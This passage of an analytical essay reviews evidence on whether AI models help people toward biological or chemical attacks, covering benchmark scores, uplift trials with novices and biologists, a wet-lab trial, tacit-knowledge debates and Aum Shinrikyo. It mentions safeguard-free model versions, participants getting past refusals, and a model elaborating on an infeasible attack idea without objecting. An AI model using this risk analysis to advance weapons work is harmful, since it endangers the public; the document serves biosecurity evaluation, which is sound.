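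The absolute increase in the chance of success determines how many more attacks succeed, but researchers can't measure it directly because they can't have people attempt real attacks. Instead, they measure how much the AI improves performance on a safer task. An AI that triples scores on that task may not triple the chance of a successful attack, and it can't if that chance is already 50%. Even when the ratio is the same for real attacks, it is of little use without a baseline, because three times a one-in-a-million chance is still very small.

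### Why a test score doesn't measure uplift

The easiest evidence to gather about a model comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories, and some of its questions include images. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. On a question with five statements, a random guess would be right 1 time in 32. Experts who could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues, averaged about 22%.

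Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 test on which the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the virologists' own specialisms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the developer's published report on its tests of the model, gives a score of 58% on the test. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 57% earlier in the year, so the test no longer distinguishes very well between Anthropic's strongest models.

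These scores measure what a model can do alone with a clearly worded question. Uplift could be much smaller than they suggest, because the user might have found the answer anyway, might not know what to ask, or might not recognise a good answer. It could also be larger, because a person can question several models for hours and check one against another. The test may also not cover the step where people get stuck. Researchers therefore have to test people using a model to measure uplift.

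### The trials of 2024

Two early trials measured uplift using written plans, and neither found a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to attribute to chance. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, reports one of these trials, in which teams planned an attack on paper with or without a language model. Teams using one model wrote slightly worse plans than teams with only the internet, and teams using another model wrote slightly better ones.

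OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students with some training. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale, and that of the students' answers by 0.25 points.

People have often cited these trials as evidence that language models don't help with biological weapons, but they were too small to show that. Suppose 25 experts have the model and 25 don't, and their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points (an invented but plausible figure). The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

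2.5 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.7 points

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 1.4 points here. A real gain of 0.88 points would therefore usually go undetected. The trials are better evidence against a very large effect than against a gain of that size, and they apply only to models that are long out of date.

The studies also measured slightly different things. The RAND teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so their results show how much a product helps its users. OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer restrictions, which comes closer to measuring what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, or who had an equally good open-weight model.

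### Novices with the models of 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested much stronger models on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having the models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program but were also new to biology, typically did one long coding task each, with or without the models. Those with access could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

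The models multiplied the novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, which is a little misleading because odds aren't the same as chances. Without the models, the novices were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a chance of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. (Zhang and colleagues put it at "over 17%".) Accuracy therefore rose by 12 or 13 percentage points, to about three and a half times its level without the models, and the novices still got most answers wrong.

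The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Novices with the internet | Novices with models | Experts with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices using the models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The exception was a test of molecular biology techniques, where the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. However, the novices had the advantage of more time. They had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

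In the long virology exercise, the models made no detectable difference. Both groups had been given the published paper that described the method, so nobody had to search for it. Much of the uplift on other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right knowledge quickly, which a patient person might be able to do without AI, but more slowly. This evidence is weak because only 15 people did the exercise and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

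The models often scored higher alone than novices who could consult them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, where the novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of that test's questions posted in full online, which makes the novices' lead less convincing.

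On most of the tests, a novice would have done better by copying the best model's answer. Scale AI, the company where several of the researchers worked, concludes that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on its capability. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use models better, even if the models stopped improving.

Novices were also poor judges of when to trust their own answers. When those with the models were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake loses a mark on a benchmark, but it could waste months in a laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that models from mid-2025 often gave novices wrong advice in the lab.

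One of the study's most alarming claims has weak support. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with the models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and they infer that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But they used language models to code what participants wrote for signs of difficulty, and participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The coding also seems unreliable, since it recorded at least one model refusal for 22% of the participants who weren't allowed to use models.

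### Trained biologists writing plans

Anthropic has run similar trials with experts. To test Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task that scientists had already carried out and published. Six had only the internet, ten had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Each biologist had 16 hours. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times.

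Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the group with only the internet. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 in five attempts on its own, so the biologists don't seem to have added much. The best protocol by a person still had two critical failures.

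These averages are less precise than they look. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, which may have helped, and with about ten people in each group, a difference of one failure could easily be chance.

Reducing the number of failures is also different from succeeding. A simple model shows how the two are related. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the others, and a protocol had f of them on average, then

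chance of a protocol with no critical failure = (1 − f/18)^18

With an average of 6.6 failures, this gives a chance of about 0.03%, and with 4.3 it gives 0.7%, which is 27 times as high but less than one percentage point more. At 1.8, the average below which Anthropic would treat the result as notable, the chance would be 15%. So a steady fall in the number of mistakes might make little practical difference for a long time and then suddenly make a large one. The exact percentages shouldn't be taken seriously, because real mistakes aren't independent, since someone who misunderstands one step will probably get related steps wrong too. Anthropic also points out that even a perfect protocol would be hard for an expert to carry out.

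In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model. They noticed that when a participant proposed an idea that couldn't work, the model sometimes elaborated on it instead of objecting.

Anthropic also asks specialists to judge how much a model helps them, on a scale from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (as much as a world-leading expert). Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

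Another exercise with Mythos 5.1 involved a defensive task. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imagined engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did notice some technical problems that the model had missed.

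Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar figures from Anthropic's November tests of Mythos 5.2. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 people in one and 14 in the other said the work would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

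This is uplift in speed, which could matter a great deal to someone who has to plan in secret while holding down a job. But the baseline is a guess by participants or graders about what would have happened without the AI, rather than a result from people who actually tried. None of the plans has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so being able to write one in two days instead of three weeks is a fairly modest gain.

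Mowshowitz doubts that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden leap in a model's abilities. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB means chemical and biological), urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to commission independent risk assessments. Both points seem right, since so much currently depends on groups of about ten people recruited by the company that sells the model.

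### Whether novices or experts matter more

Some researchers think that trials should focus on experts. An expert knows what to ask and can reject a bad answer. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. An expert may also be stuck on only one or two steps, so a little help could be enough. If experts benefit from each improvement first, a regulator who waits until novices can succeed will have missed the earlier danger from experts.

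History offers some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and Ivins, the anthrax suspect, was also an expert. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying uses of Claude that Anthropic had found and blocked, all of them by scientists. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scientists ask most of the advanced questions about biology, and a few of those will look worrying even if nobody means any harm. Anthropic has also said that without safeguards Claude Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

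The main argument for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 300 million novices and 200,000 experts, and that one person in a million in each group would attempt a biological attack. That gives 300 novices and, on average, 0.2 of an expert. If an expert has a 10% chance of success, we should expect 0.02 successful attacks by experts. Novices would match that if each had a chance of

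0.02 / 300 ≈ 1 in 15,000

An AI that raised each novice's chance of success from zero to 1 in 15,000 would therefore double the expected number of attacks. No feasible trial could detect this directly, because even with 15,000 novices using the AI, researchers would expect to see only one success. A trial in which every novice fails is therefore some reassurance that any particular novice would fail, but much less that all novices would.

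The calculation assumes that novices and experts are equally willing to attack. If Amodei is right that people able to do great harm tend not to want to, novices matter even more. But many of the 300 would probably give up within a week.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is poor protection. If so, novices may have less to learn than people who focus on experts assume.

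The trials don't settle whether experts or novices gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts' accuracy improved by over three times as much as students', although neither gain was statistically significant. But experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people are also worst at noticing mistakes in subjects they don't know.

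The arguments about timing and about numbers are compatible. AI may well make experts more dangerous first, but novices may still account for more of the danger later.

Many people fall between novices and experts, such as biology undergraduates and laboratory technicians. They far outnumber people with doctorates, and they know enough to catch some of a model's errors. Anthropic came close to testing this group when it had some of its fellows, who had scientific training, try to design a dangerous biological agent with Mythos 5.1. The model did a substantial part of the design work, but the plans were only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the laboratory methods and practical arrangements. The fellows also found that they needed their own expertise to get useful answers from the model.

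## Tacit knowledge: does written advice work in the laboratory?

Somebody still has to carry out even a perfect plan, and the trials of written work don't test that step. Many specialists think most novices would fail at it. Success in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical material, depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned through practice or from a teacher. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) illustrates the idea with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most cyclists couldn't explain how they stay upright, and written instructions wouldn't help a beginner much.

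If these specialists are right, an AI that only communicates can't supply what a would-be attacker lacks, and premise 3 of the argument fails for biological weapons.

### What the weapons programmes needed

The best-known version of this objection is in Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that developing a biological weapon is slow and expensive, and rarely achieves what its backers hoped for, however much they spend. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to handling, so they behave unpredictably, and working with them takes specialised knowledge.

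Written documents hold only part of this knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes in the book that researchers usually modify a common protocol for their own use but rarely record the changes (quoted in Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). A protocol tends to reach a new laboratory along with a person who can demonstrate it.

Her most telling example, which she retells in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute in Russia that designed it sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't produce it. A team from the institute had to come to work beside them. Even then, the factory needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to its own equipment and conditions, and it took five years to achieve production.

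She gave further examples in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Leading virologists at a new Soviet facility spent about five years learning to do weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about the organisms they worked with.

This is good evidence that instructions alone were not enough, because the people who received them were professionals. It is weaker evidence about a small attack today, because the Soviet factory was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which is much harder than growing a small amount. Some of the delay probably came from bad management. According to Eden's summary of the book, central planning, shortages, secrecy and political interference led Soviet staff to concentrate on "correct" procedure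 and sometimes to fake results.

Unlike a protocol, a language model can also answer questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner can't judge whether the model's answer is right, and that even flawless instructions would not give the beginner the skill to follow them or adjust them to local conditions.

### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Jefferson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge, following the sociologist Harry Collins and an earlier paper by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they can't find the words, don't want to share it or have never had a practical reason to. Olvera's essay on AI and biological risk, *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of knowing that a particular incubator runs hot in warm weather.

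Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body has learned to do. Olvera compares a biologist's thumb on a pipette, a tool for moving small amounts of liquid, to a guitarist's finger on a string. Communal tacit knowledge develops when specialists from different fields work as a team, and no single member has all of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says it tends to disappear when the team splits up.

An AI should be most useful for weak tacit knowledge, because somebody has often mentioned the missing detail in a forum or an obscure thesis, and a model can find it or guess it. Before today's chatbots existed, Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had already eroded some tacit knowledge. For somatic knowledge, a model can tell a beginner what to practise and comment on a photograph of the result, but the beginner still has to practise. A model's training also covers something of every discipline,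 so it might replace some of the textbook knowledge in a team. It seems less likely to replace what a team has learned from months of working on one problem.

Personal tacit knowledge also tends to decay without regular practice, according to a 2011 essay in The New Atlantis. Someone who earned a biology degree ten years ago and hasn't been in a laboratory since may therefore be closer to a novice than the degree suggests.

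### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI adds to biology, tested whether language models help novices do real laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 people signed up to work in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half had a background in biological subjects.

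The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI answers in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask an expert.

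All participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models. For each task, they received a goal but no protocol. Nobody explained the equipment to them, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

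The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with low-risk materials. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself) formed the core. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
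| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people with only the internet completed the core tasks, compared with four people with AI. Novices using the same generation of models had outscored experts on written virology questions, but the benefit of AI did not carry over to these laboratory tasks.

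The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But leaving out the people who dropped out makes this comparison less reliable. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA.

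The same few people seem to have succeeded at all the core tasks. Participants had to pass the cell task before attempting the virus task, so completing the core meant passing both the DNA and virus tasks. If success at those two were unrelated, about 2% of the internet group (18% × 12%) and 3% of the AI group (16% × 18%) would have passed both. The actual rates were two to three times as high. Some novices are evidently much better at these tasks than others, so the average result is a poor guide to what the best novices can do.

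Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used them most did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That fits the idea of somatic knowledge, since a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Between the second week and the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

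### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

Hong and colleagues summarise the main result as a risk ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by the other's:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.0519 / 0.0658 = 0.79

The trial doesn't show whether AI helped or hindered novices. The ratio of 0.79 suggests that AI made them about a fifth less likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the low end would mean that AI cuts success to 1.6%, and the high end would mean that AI raises it to 17%. One more success in the AI group would have made the ratio 0.99, and two more would have made it 1.18.

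The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. When so few people succeed, even a large effect is easy to miss. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

They combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence. A credible interval is easier to interpret than a confidence interval because, if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies inside it. The model estimates a probability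 of about 86% that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, it estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they already knew that few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. It still seems the best available guess, and it points to a modest benefit.

The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect, because both intervals exclude a fivefold gain. They don't exclude a doubling, which would matter a good deal if many people were making the attempt. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI fails to help novices in the laboratory, since a result of no effect would need a narrow interval around 1.

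### A smaller pilot at Los Alamos

In an earlier study, AI had seemed to help more. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none of whom had worked in a wet lab, to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

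Chance could easily produce these results. If the AI made no difference and four of the ten were always going to succeed on their first attempt, a random split would put at least three of those four in the AI group 26% of the time. The equivalent figure for the totals after two attempts is 50%.

An expert also helped participants who were stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and makes the pilot a poor test of what people can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory makes a stronger claim in its summary, writing that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

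The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used the AI. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should record in detail where people succeed and fail, instead of seeking statistical significance with a few volunteers. They also suggest splitting the work into separate parts, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next.

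### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecasts for completing the core tasks were too high for both groups, especially the one with AI:

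| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and made the worst predictions, although with only 17 of them this could be partly chance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley noticed something similar when she interviewed former weapons scientists. They first told her that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked them to go through the process stage by stage, they kept mentioning further things the terrorists would need to know, until they concluded that it wasn't so simple. People who have had a skill for decades may forget that they had to learn it. This supports her view of tacit knowledge and is a reason for caution when experts say that novices could easily do their job.

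The forecasters also estimated the chance that a disease outbreak caused by people, by accident or on purpose, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. An adjustment of that size is sensible, because the trial's intervals were so wide and the risk doesn't depend only on novices.

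When the forecasters imagined a repeat in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of people without it did, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. But they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

### What such a trial can tell us

A researcher who helped to run the Active Site trial wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial may underestimate how much the same model could help people who had learned to use it well. For example, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model to diagnose the problem. Other companies can also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. The researcher accepts, however, that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores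 alone.

The trial also addressed only one threat model, a novice attempting wet-lab work they couldn't otherwise do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work and assessed the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. A real attacker would therefore have a harder time than these participants, although they could also take longer than eight weeks.

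Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that evidence of this kind should be read by separating what an experiment measured from what people want to conclude from it. She points out that a model's ability to spot errors planted in published protocols doesn't show that it can help someone whose own experiment has failed. Active Site's result needs the same care. The study measured whether beginners with mid-2025 models finished certain tasks in a certain time. It didn't directly measure whether good written advice works in a laboratory, because the models' advice may not have been good.

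### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Often it wasn't. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published a study of the AI group's questions to the models and the notes in their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before joining anything together. That choice requires only reading and reasoning, so a language model ought to be good at it.

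The original analysis made the choice look easy. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, it counted 56 as having requested the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. On those figures, nearly everyone knew what to do and most lacked the skill to do it. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. The notebooks gave a different picture:

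| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More than half of the 60 were therefore attempting something that could not have worked, however skilled they were in the laboratory. Of the 29 whose choice was workable, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the success rate among everyone who had requested materials.

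The 41% success rate probably overestimates how well the others would have done with a workable choice. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the hands-on stage anyway. Of the 29 people who made a workable choice, 17 still failed. Hands-on skill was therefore still a serious obstacle, but it accounted for less of the failure than the first analysis suggested.

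If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the DNA task, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did. Better advice on this task alone could not have raised the AI group's success rate for the whole core above 18%, because only 18% of the group produced the virus. But a rate of 18% would still have been nearly three times the internet group's, so bad advice could have hidden a substantial benefit.

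Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because beginners often don't know which details to mention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a novice can't spot a model's errors also matters less as errors become rarer. These improvements don't affect her other point, that correct instructions don't confer skill.

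### Weeks or years of practice

The two sides disagree most about how long that skill takes to acquire. Jia and colleagues, also from SecureBio, think "tacit knowledge" lumps together abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while carrying out a protocol in the right order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. They put adapting a protocol to new conditions at months to years, and working out the cause of an undocumented failure at years. They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest route to misuse doesn't need it.

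Olvera thinks even the basics are harder. She describes biology as an apprenticeship, in which people improve by failing repeatedly under someone with years of experience, and reports that students sometimes need 50 or more attempts to get a delicate transfer of liquid right. Someone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to find out why their experiments were failing, or might never find out. A reader with laboratory experience commented on the essay that this was slightly exaggerated, because most of the work requires only basic coordination and first-year chemistry.

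Both sides cite the same student competition, iGEM, in which teams engineer living cells. Jia and colleagues argue that the 7,500 students who take part each year, including some still at school, show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills quickly. Jefferson and colleagues report that senior academics give the teams a lot of guidance, and that students with biological training tend to do most of the bench work. One student who had hoped to learn bench work gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time. So iGEM mainly suggests that beginners can learn quickly when they have teachers, and someone planning an attack would have trouble finding a teacher.

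The Active Site participants are a better test because they had no teacher. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive through several rounds of growth, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye. This result supports Jia and colleagues. But about a fifth of all participants never measured small volumes of liquid accurately enough to pass, one of the most basic laboratory skills, even after up to eight weeks.

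The two sides are also partly discussing different achievements. Jia and colleagues are writing about producing a pathogen at all, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is writing about a working weapon, which requires several further stages after the laboratory. Beginners might learn to produce a pathogen within months and still have no realistic prospect of making a weapon.

### What a repeat could settle

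Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. A repeat would help distinguish their explanation from the critics'. If bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, people using current models should choose correctly far more often, and more of them should finish. If the main obstacle was hands-on skill, they should choose correctly, but about as many should fail at the bench as before.

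A repeat of the same size could detect only a dramatic change. If p is the success rate without AI and q the rate with it, a trial has about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when

people in each group ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a trial as large as the first could detect a rise to 25%, which would take about 60 people in each group. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 320 in each group. If the forecasters are right that only 7% will succeed with 2026 models, no feasible trial could distinguish that from no effect. Testing the DNA task alone is more promising, since detecting a rise from 18% to 32% would take about 150 in each group.

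The trial would be more informative with a third group that had no AI but received a correct protocol that an expert had written and checked for that laboratory. If most of this group failed, that would strongly support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that text can't replace skill, however good the text is. If most succeeded, the remaining question would be how often a model's advice is as good as the expert's.

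Time is a bigger obstacle to running these trials than money. The first trial took four people more than a year, during which companies released four new leading models. The METR post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a written test. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from the quicker tests that companies do before each release. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a company could then tighten its safeguards, though this wouldn't work for an open-weight model.

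Researchers would also learn little about trained biologists from another trial of novices, because biologists already have much of the tacit knowledge that beginners lack. The METR writer wants pilot trials with experts to start now. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research would need closer supervision to keep it from producing something dangerous.

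## From laboratory skill to a biological or chemical attack

A beginner who mastered the laboratory work would still have to stay committed for months, obtain the materials, produce a working agent, release it in a way that harms people, and avoid attracting attention throughout. An attack fails if any of these steps fails, so help with one may change very little.

### What help with one step is worth

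Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance at each of five steps: intent (meaning that they don't give up), materials, production, delivery and avoiding detection. These are invented numbers, and each is the chance of success given that the earlier steps went well. The chance of getting through all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

Moderate help with every step can be much more dangerous than perfect help with one step. If an AI made one step certain, the overall chance of success would rise to 6%. If it raised the chance of each of the five steps to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 33%.

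The value of helping with one step also depends on how hard that step was. Suppose production has a 1% chance of success and each of the other four steps has an 80% chance. The overall chance is then 0.4%, and an AI that raised the chance for production to 50% would raise the overall chance fiftyfold, to 20%. A sceptic who points out that a model helps with only one step must therefore also show that some other step is the bottleneck.

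Attackers can sometimes try again. If the attacker in the first example had three attempts each at materials and production, the chance of success at each of those steps would rise to 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, and the overall chance would triple to nearly 10%. An AI that only saved time could produce this increase by allowing more attempts, though each extra attempt would also add to the risk of getting caught.

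This arithmetic can easily mislead. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) divides the process more finely, into a malicious intention, a biological idea, genetic data, a live organism, tests and finally a release. Anyone who kept splitting the process and gave each step a 50% chance could make an attack look almost impossible, since ten such steps would give about 0.1%. But smaller steps are easier, so their chances should be higher.

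A model that only writes can advise on all of these steps, including those outside the laboratory. The specialists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic described it as very strong at logistics, covert working methods and choosing scenarios. They also rated the attack scenarios they developed with it as largely feasible. However, experts were steering the model, and nobody tried to carry out a scenario.

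### What Aum Shinrikyo managed to do

The standard historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo. The fullest history of its weapons work is probably *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It draws partly on interviews with imprisoned members. The cult had money, land, laboratories, scientifically trained members and a leader who wanted mass death. It worked on biological weapons for several years in the early 1990s and repeatedly tried to release them in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody.

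Its chemists had more success. In June 1994 the cult released a nerve agent in Matsumoto, killing eight people, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring thousands. But the factory it built to make the agent in bulk never worked as intended. The cult rushed the subway attack because its leaders expected a police raid, so the agent was impure and the method of release was crude.

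After the Matsumoto attack, the police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims, and the cult was still free to attack again nine months later. Avoiding detection may therefore be easier than it looks in hindsight, at least for a group that the police aren't already watching closely.

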